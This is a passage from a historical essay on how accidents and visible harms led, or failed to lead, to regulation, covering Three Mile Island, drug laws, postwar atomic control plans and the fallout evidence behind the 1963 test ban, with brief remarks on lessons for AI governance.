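Much of the response to the Three Mile Island accident was reasonable, given what the accident revealed about other reactors. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in September 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so the consequences were minor, and the crew at Three Mile Island was never warned about it. A government study had estimated in 1975 that an accident like this would happen once in every 250 to 25,000 years of a reactor's operation. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary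 principle and false alarms* that the estimate left out human error. With dozens of reactors running, that range meant anything from an accident every few years to one every few centuries, and Three Mile Island was strong evidence for the higher rate.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued more generally in 1987 that people respond to an accident partly as a signal of further accidents. An accident in a poorly understood technology can therefore have enormous social consequences without killing anyone, while a train crash that kills many people may have few.

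Fear and confusion also played a part in the response to Three Mile Island. In Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004), the chapter on Thursday is titled "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and the chapter on Friday is titled "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". That Friday, the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area, and well over 100,000 people left. Americans had also been arguing about nuclear power for years. The NRC already had the power to impose new conditions on plants, whereas the FDA in 1937 had needed a new law.

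Orders for new American reactors had already slowed before the accident, which people often also blame for ending their construction. Utilities ordered only 11 between 1975 and 1978, Hansen and Tickner note, because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

### Why some harms lead to rules

Political scientists call such occasions focusing events. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm. The damage falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Three Mile Island qualifies because it revealed that worse harm was possible. Harm spread across many places or groups rarely qualifies.

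Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster matters more when organised groups are ready to use it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, broke a deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law that had lasted more than a decade, just as the elixir had broken a deadlock over drug law.

Without a focusing event, even proven harm can continue for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces the first credible warning for each of 14 hazards and the response to it. The first such warning about asbestos came in 1898. A British government survey established in 1930 that the dust was scarring workers' lungs, and Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but it didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. The agency attributes such delays to the fact that the costs of prevention are tangible,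 immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. The second volume, published in 2013, adds that businesses often obstructed action on their own products.

| Case | First warning | First proven harm | Rule | Warning to rule | Harm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 1933, when the drug bill reached Congress | October 1937 | June 1938 | 5 years | 8 months |
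| Thalidomide | December 1960 | November 1961 | October 1962 | 2 years | 11 months |
| CFCs in US spray cans | June 1974 | May 1985 (ozone loss) | March 1978 | 4 years | Rule came 7 years before |
| CFCs worldwide | June 1974 | May 1985 (ozone loss) | September 1987 | 13 years | 2 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | None | June 1976 | 5 years | – |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | None confirmed in battle | October 1995 | 9 years | – |
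| Three Mile Island | September 1977 | None detectable | From 1979 | 2 years | – |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 (dust), 1999 (ban) | 33 and 101 years | 1 and 69 years |

How well people could measure a harm is a poor predictor of how quickly regulation followed. Asbestos caused measurable harm for 69 years before it was banned, while the Three Mile Island accident led to new rules quickly despite causing almost no measurable harm. Better predictors are whether an event drew everyone's attention at once and whether someone already had a rule ready.

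### Whether laws made after disasters work

A law passed in a hurry in response to one terrible story might be a bad law, and the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law was one. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before 1962, demand for these drugs should have fallen in the years after their launch, as doctors learned they were useless. Demand barely fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Meanwhile, the number of new drugs had dropped by more than half. By Seidman's account, Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year but cost them $300–400 million in lost new drugs and information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of at least $250 million a year.

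FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee that the decline in new drugs had started before 1962 and that the number of really important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he answered that deciding which drugs are important is highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson kept demanding that he name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who wasn't a pharmacologist, mentioned practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain. Within about three years, its maker had withdrawn it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and intestines. This example illustrates the harm the FDA was worried about, though it doesn't refute an estimate about hundreds of drugs.

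The pharmacologist William Wardell had better evidence. He compared the drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971, and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting drugs early than it had lost to side effects. The FDA took him more seriously than it took Peltzman. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one official distrusted anything drug companies told him. Wardell wanted to fix the system rather than abolish it, with more monitoring of drugs after they went on sale. By 1974 he was telling senators that the FDA had improved markedly. The Asterisk reviewer, a former FDA employee, thinks the American lag has since disappeared, and credits the agency with making randomised trials standard.

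Delay can still be very expensive. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

Congress had set up the FDA so that it was more likely to delay or reject a good drug than to approve a harmful one. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the mid-1970s, complained that he could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. A child injured by a drug can appear before a committee, but patients who die because a drug arrived three years late usually don't know that the delay harmed them.

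Even so, Peltzman's case was weakest on safety, and he admitted that this part was speculative. Nobody knew how many disasters like thalidomide the new rules would prevent. The 1938 law, also passed in response to a disaster, had already prevented most of the harm thalidomide could have caused in the United States.

### The harms that never happened

The same gap affects any attempt to count how often rules come late. Suppose there are 100 dangerous technologies, and governments regulate 50 in time and 50 only after a disaster. If early rules prevent disaster nine times out of ten, five of the technologies regulated early still cause one. A historian who collects disasters will find 55, of which 50 came before the rules. She might well conclude that rules follow harm 91% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

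The European Environment Agency's first volume has this problem because it includes only cases in which people ignored a warning. Its editors noticed this and invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged cases of overregulation and accepted four as genuine. The risk was real in about a third of the rest, and the science was unsettled in another third.

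Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of this study counted risks as real without demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The objection is serious because such criteria would hide false alarms. The four accepted cases are also an odd group, since two of them did not restrict a technology. One was a mass vaccination against a flu epidemic that never came, and the other was a decision to plant extra maize.

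None of these lists includes the early rules that were right. Such successes can be recognized only when another country happened to go without the rule, or when there is a good model of what would have happened without it. The United States did not approve thalidomide in the early 1960s, while West Germany, which had approved it, had thousands of victims despite having less than a third of the population. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without CFC controls and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Recombinant DNA has neither a comparison country nor a trusted model, so it is still unclear whether the 1976 guidelines prevented an outbreak or whether none would have happened anyway.

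## Hiroshima and the failure of the first control plans, 1939 to 1949

In 1939, physicists tried to restrict their own work before it had hurt anyone, as biologists would at Asilomar 36 years later. Their organiser was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge's book described the same dilemma 45 years later.

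### Warnings before the bomb

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard sought secrecy after hearing in January 1939 that a uranium nucleus could split. Nobody had yet measured whether this released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen. By mid-March their experiments suggested that each split released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Szilard and Edward Teller then outvoted Fermi, who asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers.

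Their plan for everyone else was quite well designed. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed to help, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. It had just reported that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of how many.

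Joliot had decent reasons to publish. Physicists then imagined a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, so nuclear power looked much closer than nuclear weapons, and his team might need to publish first to raise money for it. The French doubted that all their rivals would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one proposed by two refugees with no message from Fermi. They also doubted that papers passing between four countries would stay out of Germany. But Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that German officials met secretly to discuss fission a week after the April paper and immediately started a project.

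Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and another physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold a paper on making what we now call plutonium. The Germans had measured graphite badly and relied instead on heavy water, the supply of which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She concluded in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed in 1940 that America was working on a bomb because famous names had vanished from the journals.

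Szilard's best-known intervention pushed in the opposite direction. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be feasible. They feared a German one, so they wanted America to start work. Here a forecast of harm was an argument for building the technology sooner. (Grace doubts that it had much effect, since the committee Roosevelt set up doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration.)

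In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, worried about what would follow the war, met Winston Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to open talks on international control, but he didn't explain how control would work. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Ord thinks Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, hold instead that Bohr mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. They are probably right, because in September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to reject the proposal and to look into Bohr's activities.

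Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, made the clearest forecast. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned on 11 June that a surprise attack on Japan would mean "a flying start toward an unlimited armaments race" and might ruin any chance of an agreement. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. But on 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, had already recommended dropping it on Japan without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee's scientific panel considered a demonstration but reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender.

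Teller suggested in July 1945 that using the bomb in war might improve the chance of peace by showing people how bad it was. Cooper's essay describes roughly this sequence, but Teller proposed it before the bomb was used. Franck's group expected that using the bomb would make peace less likely.

### How well anyone could measure the harm

Ord puts the deaths at Hiroshima at 70,000 immediately, 140,000 within five months and 200,000 within five years, and those at Nagasaki at about 60% as many. Much of the gap between the first two Hiroshima figures comes from a disagreement between studies rather than from later deaths. American investigators in 1945 and 1946 estimated that roughly 70,000 people had died in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki, including those who died in the weeks after the bombings. Japanese researchers in the 1970s estimated that about 140,000 and 70,000 had died by the end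 of 1945.

The estimates differed mostly in how many people they assumed were in the city, about 250,000 in the American ones and about 350,000 in the later ones. Many residents had been evacuated from Hiroshima, while soldiers, commuters and conscripted Korean labourers had come in, and ration records missed many of these arrivals. The bomb also burned the local registers and killed whole families, leaving nobody to report them missing. The five-year figure is the least convincing of Ord's three, since most cancers from the radiation had not yet appeared by 1950.

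So the death toll at Hiroshima, the standard example of unmistakable harm, is uncertain by a factor of two. This made little difference to anyone's view of the bomb, because it was obvious without an exact count or a study that the bomb had destroyed a city.

Harm from radiation was harder to establish. In the weeks after the bombings, people with no visible injuries lost their hair, bled and died. The Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett described them in the London *Daily Express* on 5 September 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, suspected that such reports were Japanese propaganda, and his deputy told reporters that Hiroshima had no dangerous lingering radioactivity. The deputy was mostly right about this, because the bomb had exploded high in the air, but the explosion's initial burst of radiation had given many people a fatal dose. In November Groves told a Senate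 committee that doctors considered radiation "a very pleasant way to die".

In Japan, the American occupation introduced a press code in September 1945, and its censors suppressed or delayed accounts of the bombings until 1949. Doctors treating survivors needed permission to publish their findings, as Monica Braw describes in *The Atomic Bomb Suppressed*. American readers got their first full account from survivors in August 1946, when the *New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima". The main American plan for controlling the bomb was eleven weeks old by then. Some officials preferred the public to have only a vague idea of the bomb's effects. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a later report in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw danger in "impressing on our own democratic peoples the horrors of future wars".

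The number of deaths can't explain why people wanted to control atomic weapons in particular. American bombers had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one raid in March 1945, by Ord's figures, and ordinary bombing killed some 400,000 Japanese civilians in all, yet nobody proposed a UN authority for incendiary bombs. Hiroshima frightened people largely because they expected the next big war to do the same to every large city.

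### The law at home

Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt, signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombings. Its timing resembles that of the drug law that followed the poisoned elixir, but War Department lawyers had started drafting a bill in July 1945, before the bombings. Much of the argument in Congress was about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, and set severe penalties for leaking secrets, so it mainly protected the American nuclear monopoly rather than people who might be bombed.

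The Act also hindered an international agreement. It forbade sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that safeguards existed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the scientists who were the strongest lobby for international control spent much of 1946 fighting over the domestic bill instead.

### The plans put to the United Nations

In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with Stalin's agreement. The State Department needed a proposal to present to the commission, so it asked a committee under Dean Acheson to write one, together with consultants led by David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They finished in March.

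The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail. A country with its own uranium plants could always divert some material to bombs, and inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The report therefore proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The agency would spread its plants among countries so that no one country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages. The report admitted that this would speed up the end of the American monopoly, but held that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

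The plan had a technical weakness. It allowed countries to run their own power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the agency would make useless for bombs by adding another isotope, a variant of the same element. Other scientists soon objected that denaturing was impractical, and later experience showed they were right.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. On 14 June he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

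| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | UN agency owns them | Private industry runs them, under UN licence or inspection | No UN ownership |
| American bombs | US gives up its programme in stages | US gives up little in the early stages | US destroys them within three months |
| Violations | No fixed punishment | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish offenders, and the veto stays |

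The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto in the Security Council, to foreign inspectors, and to the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought this was unreasonable. He said that the Soviets held only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their research, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's terms were no better for the United States, which would have had to disarm first and trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating.

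Baruch spent much of the summer on the veto, which was probably the least important issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and no UN vote could prevent or replace that.

The UN commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A control treaty was pointless without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions defeated the plan. Talks continued without much hope until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Groves had usually predicted that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years. Two other leaders of the American programme, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four.

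### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think that removing any one cause of the failure would not have saved the plan. People looking for lessons about AI often blame Baruch's terms for fixing America's lead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues take this view and infer that rivals won't accept any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. A fairer plan would probably have failed in 1946 too, though their lesson for AI may still be a good one. The Acheson-Lilienthal version would still have put foreign-run mines and plants on Soviet soil, and Stalin opposed even foreign inspectors. He would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his state.

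Secrecy did a lot of damage on the American side. Groves kept better-informed critics of his twenty-year forecast quiet, and Truman believed him. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to trade it away. They didn't even know what they had: one war plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, when the country owned about seven at the end of that year. With better information, Truman might have offered more. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced a treaty, because Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. (They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so this judgement is less secure than it sounds.)

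Ord puts more weight on the chance that Churchill and Roosevelt missed in 1944. He argues that sharing the secret would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already stealing it. But the two leaders didn't know about the spying, and Ord is unsure whether Bohr's approach would have prevented an arms race.

Hiroshima also gave other governments a reason to want the bomb. Before August 1945, a government could have spent a fortune on one and got nothing. The bombing proved that a bomb could be built, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. Evidence that a weapon causes harm is also evidence that it works. The drug disasters were different, because a hundred deaths from a medicine show that the product has failed, and no rival company wants to copy it.

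### The opening after August 1945

Still, the bombings changed what people would consider. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the following months as a rare moment when influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's atomic monopoly. No other weapon of the 1940s attracted such proposals. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants seem to have believed in their plan, and even hard-headed officials went along with it for a time. In an October 1945 poll, 67% of Americans wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, though only 17% favoured control through the Security Council.

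The chance for an agreement did not last long. In February 1946, reports of Soviet spies turned many people against sharing anything, and by the middle of the year Truman's administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted much of the original plan, asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

It is also hard to tell how much the harm, rather than the end of secrecy, created the opening for control. Before 6 August 1945 the bomb was secret, so hardly anyone could discuss it. The attack on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people and revealed the weapon's existence on the same day, and most of the serious thinking about control began after that. Franck's group had wanted to reveal the bomb without killing anyone. Perhaps a demonstration in a desert would have moved nobody, but there is no such case to compare.

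Teller was therefore right that a bombed city would get people's attention, and Franck's group was right that an arms race would follow. Visible harm put international control on the agenda within months but did not bring it about. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The first major treaty to restrict them, the test ban, came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima.

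## How fallout was measured and led to the 1963 test ban

The Hiroshima bomb left little fallout. The bomb tests of the 1950s killed very few people immediately, but they spread radioactive material over the whole planet, and some of the people who got cancer from it would never know that a bomb was the cause. This fallout is the closest nuclear case to a diffuse harm, and it helped bring about the 1963 test ban after scientists had found ways to measure it.

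### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the UN. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to force light nuclei together, which can release far more energy. Castle Bravo's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium in the fuel, would add nothing to the yield. The explosion vaporised about ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), and much of this came down as radioactive ash.

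According to the Arms Control Association, the Americans had moved islanders away before earlier tests but not before this one. Within six hours, ash was falling on 82 people from Rongelap, and by the next day it had reached another 167 on Utrik. Three researchers from the US National Cancer Institute, writing in American Scientist (2006), estimated that the Rongelap group received 1.4 to 2 gray from radiation outside their bodies. A dose of 4 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, kills almost half the people who receive it. Their thyroid glands received much higher doses, because the ash had put radioactive iodine in their food and the thyroid concentrates iodine. A one-year-old's thyroid may have received more than 100 gray.

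A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was fishing 14 miles outside the official danger area. Its 23 crew members received between 1.7 and 6 gray during the two-week trip home and arrived sick. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. His is the most famous death attributed to fallout, but its cause is disputed. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) attributes it to a liver disease that radiation had "possibly aggravated".

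The US government had meant to keep the test secret, but the crew's return made this impossible. Japanese campaigners collected tens of millions of signatures against nuclear weapons. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests near them. American officials called the islanders' suggestions "eminently reasonable" but replied that the tests served peace, and that the islanders "had no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects". The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union might cheat. The United States continued testing, but enlarged the danger area tenfold and paid Japan $2 million.

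### From milk to teeth

Bravo's nearest victims had burns and lost their hair, but most of the world received doses thousands of times smaller, which nobody could feel. People worried most about strontium-90, which forms when uranium splits. It loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Because strontium is chemically similar to calcium, some of it ends up in their bones, where it irradiates the marrow.

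The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the tests, had been measuring strontium-90 since 1953 in a secret programme called Project Sunshine. The programme needed human bones and took many from dead infants without their parents' knowledge. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in the journal *Nature* that milk teeth would be a better source, since children all over the world shed them.

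That December, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis started the Baby Tooth Survey, directed by the physician Louise Reiss. Parents sent in teeth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived while pregnant, and whether the child had drunk breast milk or formula. The child got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". A laboratory at Washington University sorted the teeth into batches and measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium.

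A milk tooth makes a good record because its crown takes up calcium while it is forming and changes little afterwards. An incisor that fell out in 1959 reflected the child's and mother's diets in about 1952. Second molars form later than incisors; Rosenthal, who worked on the survey, reported that about 32% of an incisor's crown forms before birth, compared with 5% of a second molar's. If strontium in milk is rising, a molar will contain more than an incisor from the same child, so a laboratory that did not separate them could mistake a change in the mix of teeth for a change in fallout.

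Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Her paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, covered 20,439 teeth and found that teeth and bones formed in the same conditions took up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could be used to estimate the strontium-90 in a skeleton. Strontium-90 levels rose over the birth years she studied, in the early 1950s. The survey had collected about 320,000 teeth by the time it ended in 1970, and the average St. Louis child born in 1963 appeared to have 50 times as much strontium-90 in its teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

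The fiftyfold increase was from a level close to zero in 1950. The survey had detected exposure but not harm. According to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, it didn't follow the children to see who became ill.

Campaigners had concentrated on strontium-90, which left a lasting record in teeth, but it probably wasn't the main cause of cancer from fallout in America. Iodine-131 also reached children through milk, but it loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it was gone long before anyone could look for it in a tooth. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests might eventually give about 49,000 Americans thyroid cancer, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. Radiation from all the fallout inside people's bodies, including strontium, might cause about 650 deaths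 from leukaemia. Fewer than one in ten thyroid cancers is fatal, so the difference in deaths is smaller than the difference between these two figures.

### From a dose to a death toll

Estimating deaths from the strontium in teeth requires a theory of how small doses of radiation affect health. The usual one, the linear no-threshold model, holds that cancer risk is proportional to dose, so no dose is perfectly safe. Researchers measure the risk at high doses, mostly in survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and draw a straight line from there down to zero risk at zero dose. Supporters of the model argue that a single particle of radiation can damage a cell's DNA, so fewer particles should damage proportionally fewer cells. Critics respond that cells repair much of this damage and might repair all of it when the dose is low enough.

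The chemist Linus Pauling accepted the model and became the best-known opponent of testing. In January 1958 he gave the UN a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists said that every additional amount of radiation damages people's health and their descendants' genes. Edward Teller, by then the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, debated him on television the next month. Teller thought that small doses might be harmless or even helpful. If they were harmful, he wrote, worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight or smoking a cigarette every two months. Willard Libby, a chemist on the AEC, similarly compared fallout with natural radiation, which differs between towns by more than fallout could add.

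Pauling and Libby could both have been right, because Pauling was talking about total deaths and Libby about the risk to each person. Suppose fallout gives 10 million people 1 millisievert each. (The sievert is a unit of dose adjusted for biological effect, and for most fallout it equals the gray.) Together they receive 10,000 person-sieverts. If the risk of fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert, about 500 of them would die from it, although each person's risk has risen by only one in 20,000. The same calculation gives about one death for Three Mile Island.

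No study could detect those 500 deaths. About 2 million of the 10 million people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would shift that number by about 1,400, its square root. Researchers usually want an excess at least twice as large as the chance variation, but 500 is only about a third of it. To meet that standard, they would need to study some 320 million people, all exposed to 1 millisievert. At ten times the dose they would need only a hundredth as many people, which is why almost everything known about radiation and cancer comes from people who received a lot of it.

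Even 320 million people would be enough only if researchers knew exactly how many cancers to expect without fallout, and they don't, because smoking, diet and diagnosis keep changing. According to an estimate in American Scientist, external radiation from fallout might cause about 22,000 cancers in the United States, half of them fatal, in a population that would get some 60 million cancers anyway. Researchers would need to predict the 60 million to within 0.04%, and nobody can predict it even to within 0.1%.

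France exploded 41 nuclear bombs in the atmosphere in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (2023) compared 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who didn't, and found no clear link with radiation dose. Using models, the researchers still attributed 2.3% of the lifetime thyroid cancer risk to the tests. That would be about nine of the 395 patients, too few to detect in a comparison of this size.

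In 1962 the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the White House, gave ranges for the cancers from fallout that began at zero, because a threshold was still possible. Later evidence has mostly favoured the linear model for cancer. In a 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers who had received less than 100 millisieverts, though that is still a hundred times the dose in the example. Decades of research on the children of bomb survivors have not found the genetic damage that Pauling feared most. The linear model still has prominent critics, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on it.

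### The quarrel over inspections

Governments considering a test ban had to know whether they could detect cheating. In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva, at what became known as the Conference of Experts, to review how each kind of test could be detected. An explosion in the air produces pressure waves and leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. An underwater explosion sends sound across oceans. An explosion deep underground produces little except seismic waves, which look much like those from a small earthquake.

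The experts concluded that about 180 monitoring posts around the world could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons and distinguish them from most earthquakes. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the posts could not identify. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated.

New findings soon undermined the technical agreement. Data from American underground tests that October suggested that far more earthquakes would be hard to distinguish from a 5-kiloton bomb than the experts had thought. American physicists then calculated that a country could weaken the signal as much as 300-fold by exploding its bomb in an enormous cavity. The United States therefore wanted about 20 inspections a year. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies and offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand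 to seven, but the two governments never agreed on a number.

President Eisenhower had proposed a way around this in April 1959, by banning only tests that could be detected without inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused, and his government refused a similar offer in 1962. The pause in testing had meanwhile ended when the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The next month it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States also resumed testing, and the nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

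The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban on 2 July, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August with no provision for inspections, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

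### How much of this was due to fallout

The Baby Tooth Survey probably did not persuade Kennedy to sign the treaty, although The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) says it "ultimately persuaded" him. Eisenhower had offered much the same ban two and a half years before Reiss published anything. Even PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, which strongly praises the survey, says Kennedy was "already seeking a test ban treaty" when his science adviser received its data. The change in 1963 was in Khrushchev's answer, and the survey probably had little to do with it.

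Both leaders had reasons besides fallout to want a ban. Kennedy expected as many as 20 countries to have nuclear weapons by 1975 and hoped a ban would slow that spread. He was especially worried about China. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, so he had less reason to avoid a deal with the West. Both countries had just finished large series of tests and knew how to continue testing underground. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television on 26 July, he gave four reasons for it, and fallout was the second.

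Fallout mattered more at the beginning and the end of the process. There was very little public pressure to stop testing before Bravo, and without the pressure that followed, there might have been no negotiations for Khrushchev to come back to. Fallout also helped Kennedy win over the public and the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) credit the tooth survey with an important role at this stage, which is more plausible than The Appendix's claim.

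In the same broadcast, Kennedy spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth*, 2022). He conceded that their number might seem statistically small compared with natural hazards, but said this was not a statistical issue because even one death should concern everyone. He could not point to a single American child whom fallout had made ill, but measured exposure and a widely accepted theory of its effects were enough to make the political case for the treaty.

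Fallout's influence on the treaty's terms is harder to determine. The treaty bans the tests that cause fallout, but other countries can also detect those tests from a distance, partly because of the fallout. The rule about debris crossing borders suggests that health was a real concern. However, the final treaty left out large underground explosions, even though seismographs could identify them and the United States had proposed banning them in 1960. Both governments went on developing new weapons.

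The treaty worked very well as a health measure. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's dose from fallout peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and has since fallen by more than 90%. The dose fell even though France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.

The treaty did much less for arms control. Governments have carried out roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, and more than two-thirds of them came after the treaty, nearly all underground. The world's stockpile of warheads about doubled between 1963 and 1986. The historian Paul Boyer dates a long decline in American activism against nuclear weapons from 1963. Nuclear war had always been the greater danger, but fallout had been contaminating milk, and the end of fallout was probably one cause of the decline.

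### Who gets paid

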